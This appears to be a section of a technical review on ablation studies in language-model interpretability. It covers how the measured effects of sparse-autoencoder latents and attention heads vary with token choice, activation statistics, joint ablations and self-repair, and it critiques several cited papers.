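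Only 13.9% of latents on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B fired most strongly on the same token in two SAEs. Choosing at random among the tokens where each latent fires would have given 3.5% agreement on Gemma-2-2B. With 1,536 sequences, agreement fell to 10.0% and 9.4%, because the additional text contained more tokens where a latent could fire most strongly.

These SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, so Noël also checked six fully trained ones from Google's Gemma Scope release. Noël matched latents with similar directions across each pair of SAEs. The two latents in a match fired hardest on the same token in 30–48% of matches, and in only about 60% even when their directions were nearly identical.

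### Splitting the variance

If two SAEs give different effects for the same latent, the difference could come from the SAEs or from the tokens. To separate the two, Noël treats each measurement as a sum. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the effect of latent $i$ in SAE $j$ at token $k$:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is how much latent $i$'s average effect across all the SAEs differs from $\mu$, and $b_j$ is how much the average effect in SAE $j$ differs from $\mu$. The interaction $(ab)_{ij}$ is what remains of latent $i$'s average effect in SAE $j$ after subtracting those three terms. The last term, $e_{ijk}$, covers differences between tokens for one latent in one SAE. The variances of the latent, interaction and token terms are $v_a$, $v_{ab}$ and $v_e$.

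A large interaction can arise because different latents matter in different SAEs, or because the effects were measured at different tokens. Suppose removing latent X causes a divergence of 0.4 nats at one token and 0.1 at another, while removing latent Y causes 0.2 at every token. Which latent has the larger effect then depends on the token chosen.

| Measurement | SAE 1 | SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, at each SAE's own hardest-firing token | 0.4 | 0.1 |
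| X, at a shared token | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When each SAE uses its own token, X ranks above Y in SAE 1 and below it in SAE 2. When both use the same token, their results match completely and the interaction is zero.

Noël compared the two procedures on the same latents, 93 for Gemma-2-2B and 53 for Gemma-3-1B.

| Model | Tokens | Share of variance from the interaction | Generalisability coefficient |
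|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Each SAE's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Each SAE's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Shared | 2.4% | 0.767 |

The generalisability coefficient comes from the theory of psychological testing. It estimates how well a ranking of latents would carry over to other SAEs, as an expected squared correlation:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_{ab} + v_e/n}$$

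In this study $n$ is 6. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the measured effects carry over perfectly. Differences between latents raise the coefficient, while interaction and differences between tokens lower it. Measuring more tokens reduces the influence of $v_e$ but leaves $v_{ab}$ unchanged. Noël points out that the higher coefficients in the table are not separate evidence, because a smaller $v_{ab}$ automatically raises the coefficient.

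The result for the smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, depends partly on how one picks the shared tokens. Noël ranked candidates by the latent's lowest activation across the six SAEs, which favours tokens where the SAEs agree. Ranking by mean activation instead, among tokens where the latent fired in every SAE, raised the interaction from 2.4% to 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B but left it at 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B.

The estimator may also account for much of the fall. Noël estimates the components by the method of moments. The usual formula subtracts $v_e/6$, the variation that a random choice of six tokens would produce, from the leftover variation between the latents' averages in different SAEs. This is correct when each SAE has its own random tokens. But when the SAEs share tokens, an unusually sensitive token raises the latent's average in all of them and adds nothing to the interaction, so subtracting the full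 $v_e/6$ removes too much.

Based on the published coefficients, $v_e/6$ was about 8% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B and 9–10% on Gemma-3-1B, roughly the size of the two falls. Noël also reports that some estimates were negative before being rounded up to zero, as expected if too much was subtracted. If Noël used the usual formula, the SAEs might disagree about the latents nearly as much at shared tokens as at their own. An analysis with a separate term for each shared token would settle this. The finding that SAEs select different tokens doesn't depend on the formula.

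### Differences between a latent's own tokens

Noël's first analysis used 96 sequences and selected tokens separately for each SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, 67.4% of the variance came from differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE. Differences between latents accounted for 16.9%, the interaction for 12.5% and overall differences between SAEs for 3.2%. From these figures, the generalisability coefficient is about 0.42 with six tokens per latent and would be 0.17 with one.

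In an earlier version of the paper, Noël concluded from this analysis that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël withdrew the conclusion because the analysis couldn't separate disagreement between the SAEs from the effect of measuring them at different tokens. Only 49 of the 5,436 combinations of latent and token appeared in all six SAEs, so Noël had to measure the effects again at shared tokens. Noël withdrew five claims during the project and reports that every proposed mechanism that held up on 96 sequences failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant.

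The 67.4% comes from the analysis that Noël replaced, but the later coefficients still imply that differences between tokens made up about half the variance. Noël could explain only 0.5% of these differences using a token's position in the sequence, the latent's activation there and the rank of that activation together. All the tokens were among those that activated the latent most strongly, so activation may matter more across its full range.

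The direction of the effect also varies. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) removed each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in all the logits. Only 3 of 239 latents selected from tasks such as copying and rule-following consistently pushed the logits in one direction, as did 25 of 10,632 selected for facts about which country a city is in. The test for consistency was strict and covered one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Still, an effect measured in one context may be a poor guide even to which output tokens the latent favours in another.

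### Edit size and special tokens

Removing a latent with a high activation changes the residual stream more than removing one with a low activation. Noël asked whether the rarest tenth of latents in a trained SAE mattered more than similarly rare latents in an untrained one. Measured by KL divergence, the trained latents' effects were typically 0.68 times as large as the untrained latents' (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.96). When Noël divided the same divergences by the length of each change to the residual stream, the trained latents' effects were 1.69 times as large (1.17 to 2.50), which reversed the conclusion.

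The raw divergence measures how much the latent contributes at its actual strength. Dividing it by the edit's length comes closer to measuring how sensitive the output is to the latent's direction, but the result still depends on the edit's size. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so the normalised effect doubles when the length doubles. Dividing by the squared length would remove this dependence.

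Special tokens can also distort results. Many models add a marker at the start of every text, whose activation can be much larger than an ordinary token's. Including that position lowered one Gemma Scope SAE's explained variance, a measure of how well it reconstructs the activations, from 0.863 to −3.5. Noël lists the treatment of special tokens among the choices that can reverse a comparison, but this example shows a reversal in a reconstruction score, not in an ablation effect.

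*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some models, a few tokens have such large activations that a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. SAEs trained with different random seeds use different latents to reconstruct this direction, and many of those latents have large ablation effects. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in another training run. Skipping the first token reduces the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so researchers also need to check other positions for extreme activations.

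### Latents for single tokens

A researcher can average a latent's effect over every token where it fires instead of choosing one token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" or "Manhattan". Noël's survey of five papers that ablate single latents lists this paper among those that don't report the token position, but Cho and colleagues do describe the averaging.

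The study covers six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and three families of SAEs, each trained differently. For the ablations, Cho and colleagues selected latents whose directions closely matched the model's input vector for one token. They removed each latent one position at a time, wherever it fired in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, and averaged the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other latents with similar activations from the same SAE.

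The researchers tested nearly every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE family. In the table, a layer counts as significant if its single-token latents, taken together, lowered their tokens' logits more than the controls did. The last column gives the share of latents whose token roughly kept its rank when they read a provisional prediction from the edited layer.

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median logit change | Token kept its rank |
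|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

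In total, 178 of 208 layers (86%) had a significant effect. But in six of the seven combinations, the median latent changed the logit by less than 0.03, which would barely alter a prediction, so 86% is not the share of latents that were important.

The measured logit is also a narrow measure of a latent's effect. A latent for "triangle" fires on that word, and the researchers measured the logit for "triangle" as the next token. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so the latent could affect the model's real prediction without affecting this logit, or the reverse.

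Cho and colleagues report that ablations in later layers do more damage to the output. This holds for the Gemma models. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the mean change grew from −0.006 at layer 8 to −0.616 at layer 39. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the largest change was −1.83, at layer 1, and the change at layer 30 was only −0.11.

They also found that ablations in the first quarter of the Gemma models' layers disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablations in the last quarter. Much of this difference may be because earlier layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it on average, and one in the last quarter has about 3.

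The paper describes the Llama Scope latents as redundant because their tokens almost always kept their rank. But Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest median logit drop, so whether its latents appear important depends on the measure. The study used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, so differences between the models could also explain the contrast with Gemma Scope. Comparisons within one model are more informative. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for the token "al" lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE.

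Noël used the published description of the detector to check how common single-token latents are at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Noël found only 41–44% as many as reported, despite using about four times as much text, and could not explain the gap. This casts doubt on the detector more than on the ablations, and Noël found no reason to dispute the relation between depth and damage in Gemma-2-9B.

### What to report with an ablation effect

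Two published effects are comparable only if readers can tell how the researchers measured them. A report should state:

- Which tokens the researchers edited, where they measured the change, how many tokens they used per latent and whether they skipped special tokens. Effects vary so much between tokens that one measurement says little about the rest. A random sample of the tokens where the latent fires gives its mean effect when active, and Noël suggests that the whole distribution may be worth reporting.
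- The text the inputs came from, the amount of text and the latent's firing rate. Readers need the firing rate to convert a mean effect when active into an average effect. The amount of text matters because it can change which token is the hardest-firing one.
- The replacement value. In GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also ranked latents by resample ablation. When the researchers replaced activations at every token, only 4% of the top 50 latents had a match in another training run. When they replaced only nonzero activations, and only with other nonzero values, 83% did.
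- The output measure, including its sign and the order of the distributions in any KL divergence. In 46% of Noël's measurements, removing a latent raised the probability of the model's original top token, so signed effects would partly cancel.
- Any normalisation, along with the raw effect and the size of the edit. Readers can then tell whether a latent has a large effect because it fires strongly or because the output is sensitive to its direction.
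- The uncertainty, and what it covers. An interval based on resampling tokens leaves out variation between latents and between training runs. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, ablating the top 50 latents caused drops of 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points in three training runs. A few latents can also dominate an average. In nine Gemma Scope SAEs, Noël found that the top 5% of sampled latents accounted for 36–73% of the total effect. For tests on many latents, Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries and lets researchers stop after any number of ablations.

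## Do activation statistics find the features that matter?

Ablating every latent at many tokens takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually ablate or steer only the latents that fire strongly on the inputs of interest, or whose activations correlate with some behaviour of the model. This works only if those latents are also the ones with large effects.

The latents whose activations best predict a model's output are not always the ones that affect it most when ablated. Guo, Li and Chen give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method called FDFI had selected 39 latents for questions about national languages, based on how well their activations predicted the probability of the right answer. Zero-ablating the top latent raised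 the probability only to 0.353. Zero-ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers found this example with a rule that required gradients to select better latents than FDFI did, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

### Why observed activations don't determine an effect

Suppose two latents always fire together with equal strength, and the output always equals their shared activation. The output might depend only on the first latent, only on the second, or half on each. If both have an activation of 4, removing the first would lower the output by 4, 0 or 2 respectively. We can't tell these cases apart by collecting more data of the same kind, because the latents never vary separately, but we can by ablating one latent and leaving the other unchanged.

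Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output when the activation vector is $x$, let $x_1$ be one of the observed vectors, and let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to every difference between observed vectors. Then the function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every observed input. Any correlation, class mean or probe calculated from those inputs is therefore the same for both functions. But if $\bar u$ is the average edit, its average effect differs between them by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. Unless the average edit lies entirely within the directions in which the observed activations vary, some choice of $\zeta$ makes its effect any number at all, positive or negative.

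Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length. Each group had at most 11 test prompts, so the activations within a group could differ in at most 10 independent directions out of hundreds or thousands. For zero-ablation, the part of the average edit outside those directions typically had over 99% of the edit's length.

The argument would not apply to a sample large and varied enough to cover every direction. It is also about every function that fits the data, whereas a trained network is just one of these functions and may behave better than the worst of them. The proof shows only that activations are not guaranteed to reveal the features that matter. Experiments are needed to measure how badly they do in practice. A researcher with access to the network's weights can get the missing information from its gradients.

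### Three sources of disagreement

To turn activations into a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each latent. The probe is the straight line that best predicts the output from the residual stream's component along the latent's direction at the final position. Multiplying its slope by the average change an edit makes to that component gives a predicted effect, $\rho$. They compared this with the average attribution, $\alpha$, and proved that

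$$\rho - \alpha = \text{curvature term} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{covariance term}$$

They call the curvature term the Stein residual. Each of these examples from the paper isolates one term.

| Term | Activations and output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Activation is −1 or 1, output is its cube | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two activations are always equal, output is the second | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
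| Covariance | Activation is 0 or 2, output is its square divided by 4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

The curvature term arises because the slope of a line fitted to the observed outputs can differ from the network's gradient at those points. The omitted-variable term arises when the edit and the probe involve different activations. The probe's estimate for one latent may include the effect of a second latent that varies with it, or may leave out the effect of an edit at a position that is not among the probe's inputs. The covariance term is the same one that accounts for the difference between an average attribution and the product of mean activation and mean gradient. It is zero for steering with a fixed vector, because the edit is the same on every input.

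In the last example, the true effect of zero-ablation is −0.5, so the probe is right and the attribution is wrong. When the two disagree, the probe may still be right about the ablation, so the fair test is to compare both with real ablations.

### Predicting real ablations

Guo and colleagues did this with one SAE at one layer of each of four models. Their eleven tasks covered facts about countries and people, antonyms, the last letters of words, copying patterns from examples, indirect object identification, addition, and subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to measure effects on the log-probability of the right answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task.

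They zero-ablated each selected latent at every position except the first and kept the SAE's error. The gradient prediction used each prompt's own gradient.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
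| Pairs of latent and task whose covariance part exceeds the mean part | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |

Random guessing would get the sign right about half the time. The probe scored lower because it reads only the final position, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

They also tried probes that average over all the prompt's positions, which nearly eliminated the predictions of zero. These probes still predicted the wrong sign for the attribution about half the time in the Gemma models, 34–40% of the time in GPT-2 and about 16% in Llama. They also overestimated its size, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. The position the probe reads therefore doesn't fully explain its poor results.

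The last row of the table shows how often the covariance part of the attribution outweighs the product of mean activation and mean gradient. Adding the covariance part to the estimate from the means reversed its sign for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of pairs, in the order of the table. These figures depend on which latents one selects. With each task weighted equally, the 52% for GPT-2 falls to 32%. In the Gemma models, the covariance part was larger for only 3–4% of latents with large probe slopes that fired at the final position on at least a tenth of prompts. This fits the earlier formula, in which rare firing makes the covariance part relatively large.

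The gradient predictions are first-order approximations. In the Gemma models, they predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes, and their correlation with the true effects was about 0.6. The correlation was over 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama, but the Llama results come from only 23 latent-task pairs. When the researchers steered activations by a latent's maximum activation, the attribution had the right sign for 95–98% of the latents FDFI had selected and 65–83% of those the probe had selected. The approximation failed at five times that distance, where the error was more than half the size of the attribution for most latents.

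### Selecting latents by gradient or by activity

Most researchers only need to shortlist the right latents, which is easier than predicting effects. Guo and colleagues therefore used six rules to select sets of up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on prompts that were not used to select it. The table gives the absolute value of the average effect, in standard deviations.

| Rule for selecting latents | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
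|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference between class means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Slope of the probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Attribution did best in three of the four models, but the test favours it. The attribution rule selects latents whose effects add up in one direction, which is what the score measures. The other rules can select latents with opposite effects that cancel. FDFI, which uses no gradients, did better than attribution in Gemma-2-2B, and the 95% interval for attribution's average advantage over FDFI is −0.18 to 1.44. The choice of statistic seems to matter a great deal. Selecting by the probe's slope was nearly useless, possibly because it tended to select latents that rarely fired on the test prompts.

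Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, took reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly. For each prompt, they ranked the latents at layer 9 by mean activation over the prompt and, separately, by the mean of activation times gradient. They then zeroed the top latents from each list and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

| Latents zeroed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation × gradient |
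|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Only 18% of the roughly 51 latents at the top of the activation list were also at the top of the gradient list. The gap between the lists was wider at layers 20 and 31, where zeroing the top latents reduced accuracy to about 70–74% with the activation list and below 10% with the gradient list. Zeroing latents from the bottom of either list left at least 96% of answers intact at all three layers, so the drops do not come from errors in the SAE's reconstruction.

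The list ranked by activation times gradient is also more specific to the question. For different questions about the same passage, the top latents by activation were 90% the same, compared with 50% for activation times gradient. Most of the text in these prompts is the passage, so activations mainly reflect the passage, while the gradient picks out the latents that affect a particular answer. This gives the gradient list an advantage in this test, because Shu and colleagues calculated the gradient from the answer they were trying to disrupt. Their result shows which latents matter to that answer, but those latents could still have small average effects.

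### Firing rate

How often a latent fires is an even simpler statistic. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared it with attributions in 20 SAEs of four designs. They called a latent causal if its mean absolute attribution over all inputs passed a threshold, normally set so that 2% of latents passed in a reference SAE. In three designs, rarely firing latents were more often causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, the correlation was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka explain the exception by this selection rule, which makes latents that fire often also tend to fire more strongly. Attribution is proportional to activation, so these latents score higher.

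Averaging over all inputs should favour latents that fire often, as it favoured latent B over latent A. If rare latents are still more likely to pass the threshold, they must have much larger attributions on the inputs where they are active, either because they fire more strongly or because the output is more sensitive to them.

However, correlations as strong as −0.70 can't have been computed across individual latents if only 2% of them counted as causal. If a share $q$ of latents counts as causal and few latents have identical firing rates, the rank correlation between firing rate and being causal can't exceed $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$ in size. This limit is 0.24 for 2%, and reaching 0.70 would require at least a fifth of the latents to be causal. Either this test used a much looser threshold, or each data point was a whole SAE. In the second case, the correlation would mean that SAEs whose latents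 fire less often have more latents above the threshold. This could happen simply because the same total effect is divided among fewer active latents, and it would not help anyone choose between latents in one SAE.

The word "causal" can also be misleading here. Sarkar and Deka report that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. A latent that passes their threshold may therefore have little effect when ablated.

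Sarkar and Deka's main experiment has a related difficulty. Across SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, while the number of causal latents grew only 4.35-fold. They conclude that most of the extra latents have little influence on the output. But larger SAEs often split one latent into several that fire in different contexts. If four new latents each fire on a quarter of the original's tokens and have the same effect there, each has a quarter of the original's average effect, so all four could fall below a fixed threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the causal count grew 21-fold, which fits this explanation. However, a second set of results in the same paper conflicts with it, showing growth of at most 4.7-fold at a quarter of the threshold.

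### Matching directions

Some researchers judge latents by their directions without using activations. For example, they may count a concept as found if an SAE has a latent whose direction closely matches the concept's. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this rule on a toy network whose true features were known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations and counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

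Ablating the matching latent had no effect for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one. Bal calls these matches causally inert. These latents never fired when their features were present, even though some pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the feature.

One cause is that the network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. A comparison that ignores the sign matches the same latent to both features, but the latent's activation can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. For five such pairs, ablating the latent had exactly zero effect on the output for the other feature, but Bal could still change that output by steering along the latent's direction. In GPT-2 small, Bal looked for 83 concepts and found matches for seven, one of which was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

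In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied which SAE latents survive pruning, which compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. They trained SAEs before and after pruning and counted a latent as surviving if the second SAE had a latent with a closely matching direction. Rarely firing latents survived more often. With the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

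They then ablated the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched latents in each unpruned model, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence.

| Model | Best-matched latents | Worst-matched latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.497 | 0.498 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival does not predict causal importance, but their numbers are suspiciously large and similar. Removing one latent rarely changes a prediction by 0.5 nats or more, and these are averages over 100 latents and 64 prompts. The published procedure encodes the activations, zeroes one latent, decodes the rest and puts the result back in the model, with no mention of restoring the SAE's error. These SAEs left 36–41% of the variance unexplained, so most of the divergence may come from the error shared by every run. If so, the latents' own effects would appear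 only in the small differences between columns. The difference of 0.011 nats for Gemma 2 2B is about as large as many single-latent effects. The published comparison therefore doesn't rule out that surviving latents matter more. Repeating the experiment with the error restored would show whether they do.

Selecting latents by both direction and activation works better than selecting them by direction alone. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely about factual statements, and used a probe that reads truthfulness from its activations. The model's answer changed on 6.1% of statements when they ablated the 16 latents whose directions best matched the probe's direction, on 17.6% when they ablated 16 latents selected by activation as well as direction, and on about 1% when they ablated random latents.

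Tiwari and colleagues also ranked latents by the average size of the gradient alone. Ablating the 16 latents that ranked high on both this list and the list of matching directions changed about 13% of answers. Because this ranking ignores activation, it can place a latent high when the model is very sensitive to it, even if the latent hardly ever fires.

### What activations are good for

Zero-ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so a researcher can use activations to rule out most latents with certainty and without extra computation. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, about 103 of 131,000 latents were active per prompt, so a researcher ablating latents one at a time would have had to test only those. The same check would have exposed Bal's inert matches, since those latents did not fire when their features were present.

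Among active latents, activation determines the size of the edit that ablation makes. Ranking latents by activation therefore predicts the order of their effects well if the output is about equally sensitive to all of them, as Picozzi's 303 ablations suggest can roughly be the case. The ranking is poor when sensitivity varies a lot, as it evidently did in the reading-comprehension experiment. When the weights are available, one backward pass measures the output's sensitivity to every latent on a prompt, so there is little reason to rank by activation alone.

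Activation statistics also describe the inputs a latent responds to, which an ablation can't do, and they give its firing rate. The better statistics, such as FDFI, can compete with attributions for making a shortlist. However, the shortlist may leave out a latent with a weak activation and a large effect. Ablating a random sample of the active latents left off the list would give an estimate of how much it misses.

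## Ablating several components together

An ablation's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network as well as on the input. Removing a component can do far more or far less harm than it would in the intact model if a researcher has already removed other components or is holding them at fixed values.

Let $v(S)$ be the harm from ablating every component in a set $S$ on one input, such as the fall in the right answer's logit. The harm from removing component $A$ after $S$ is then

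$$v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S)$$

When $S$ is empty, this is the effect of ablating $A$ alone. The interaction between $A$ and $B$ is $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})$, the part of the joint harm that the two single ablations don't account for.

### An OR and an AND

Suppose a network outputs 1 if component A or component B is active and 0 otherwise, and both are active on the current input. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough, but removing both lowers the output to 0. If the network instead needs both components to output 1, removing either one lowers the output to 0, and removing the other afterwards has no further effect.

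| Harm to the output | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A after B | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither component matters in the OR network. In the AND network, the two single effects add up to twice the output. Joint ablations would correct both mistakes, but there are too many to run them all. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

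### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

A network can also contain a component that does little until another is ablated. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found such components in GPT-2 small while studying how it chooses between "Mary" and "John". Their circuit for this task has 26 attention heads. Some of them, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

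The researchers used mean ablation, taking each mean over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name occurred twice. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the right name. They noted that the circuit a researcher finds therefore depends on what has already been ablated.

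McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last token, with values from 15 other prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else unchanged.
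- The total effect is the change in that logit when later layers recompute after the ablation.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. For example, after they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top token than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

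Late MLP blocks contributed to the recovery differently. In the intact model they lower the top token's logit, and they lower it less when an attention layer that raised it is ablated. Across all the prompts, the recovery was most predictable for ablations at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the recovery there came from MLP blocks, so the image of new heads growing fits the earlier layers better. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

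Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might produce backup heads, because it trains a network to work with some activations missing. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads on text from the models' training data, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

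Experiments found self-repair in several families of models, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely. When the same head was ablated, later components could restore almost none of its direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. A fixed correction factor therefore could not convert ablation effects into direct effects.

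Part of the repair needs no other component to change its output. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $s$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $s'$, which magnifies everything that remains. If no later component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

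Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the stream shortens enough to make $s/s'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The amount of repair also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scaling factor fell on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

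They traced another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is ablated. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

### Why a small effect does not mean an idle component

If the final rescaling stays fixed, the total effect is the direct effect plus the changes in what later components contribute. A total effect near zero can mean that the component did nothing, or that it did a lot and changes in later components made up for its loss.

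McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy networks whose output is $x + f$. The component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and a later component $f$ responds to $x$. In the erasure network, $f$ always equals $-x$. In the self-repair network, $f$ is 0 while $x$ works normally and becomes $u$ when $x$ fails.

| Network | Intact output | Remove $x$ | Remove $f$ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
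| Erasure | 0 | 0 | $u$ | 0 |
| Self-repair | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | 0 |

In both networks, removing $x$ has a total effect of zero and a direct effect of $-u$. The direct effect therefore can't show whether a later component was cancelling $x$ or would replace it once it was removed. Removing both components distinguishes the two cases, because it leaves the output unchanged in the erasure network and eliminates it in the self-repair network, which behaves like the OR.

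The total effect still correctly predicts the result of deleting only $x$, but it doesn't show which component produced the output in the intact network.

### When ablation and patching disagree

A component can also look dispensable when no repair takes place. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares ablating a component with patching it. Patching here is a counterfactual ablation in which the second prompt, called the donor, leads the network to the opposite decision.

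In the theory, a network makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of a score, and each component $i$ adds a contribution $c_i$ to that score. The two interventions change the score by

$$\text{patching: } c_i(\text{donor}) - c_i(\text{receiver}), \qquad \text{ablation: } -c_i(\text{receiver})$$

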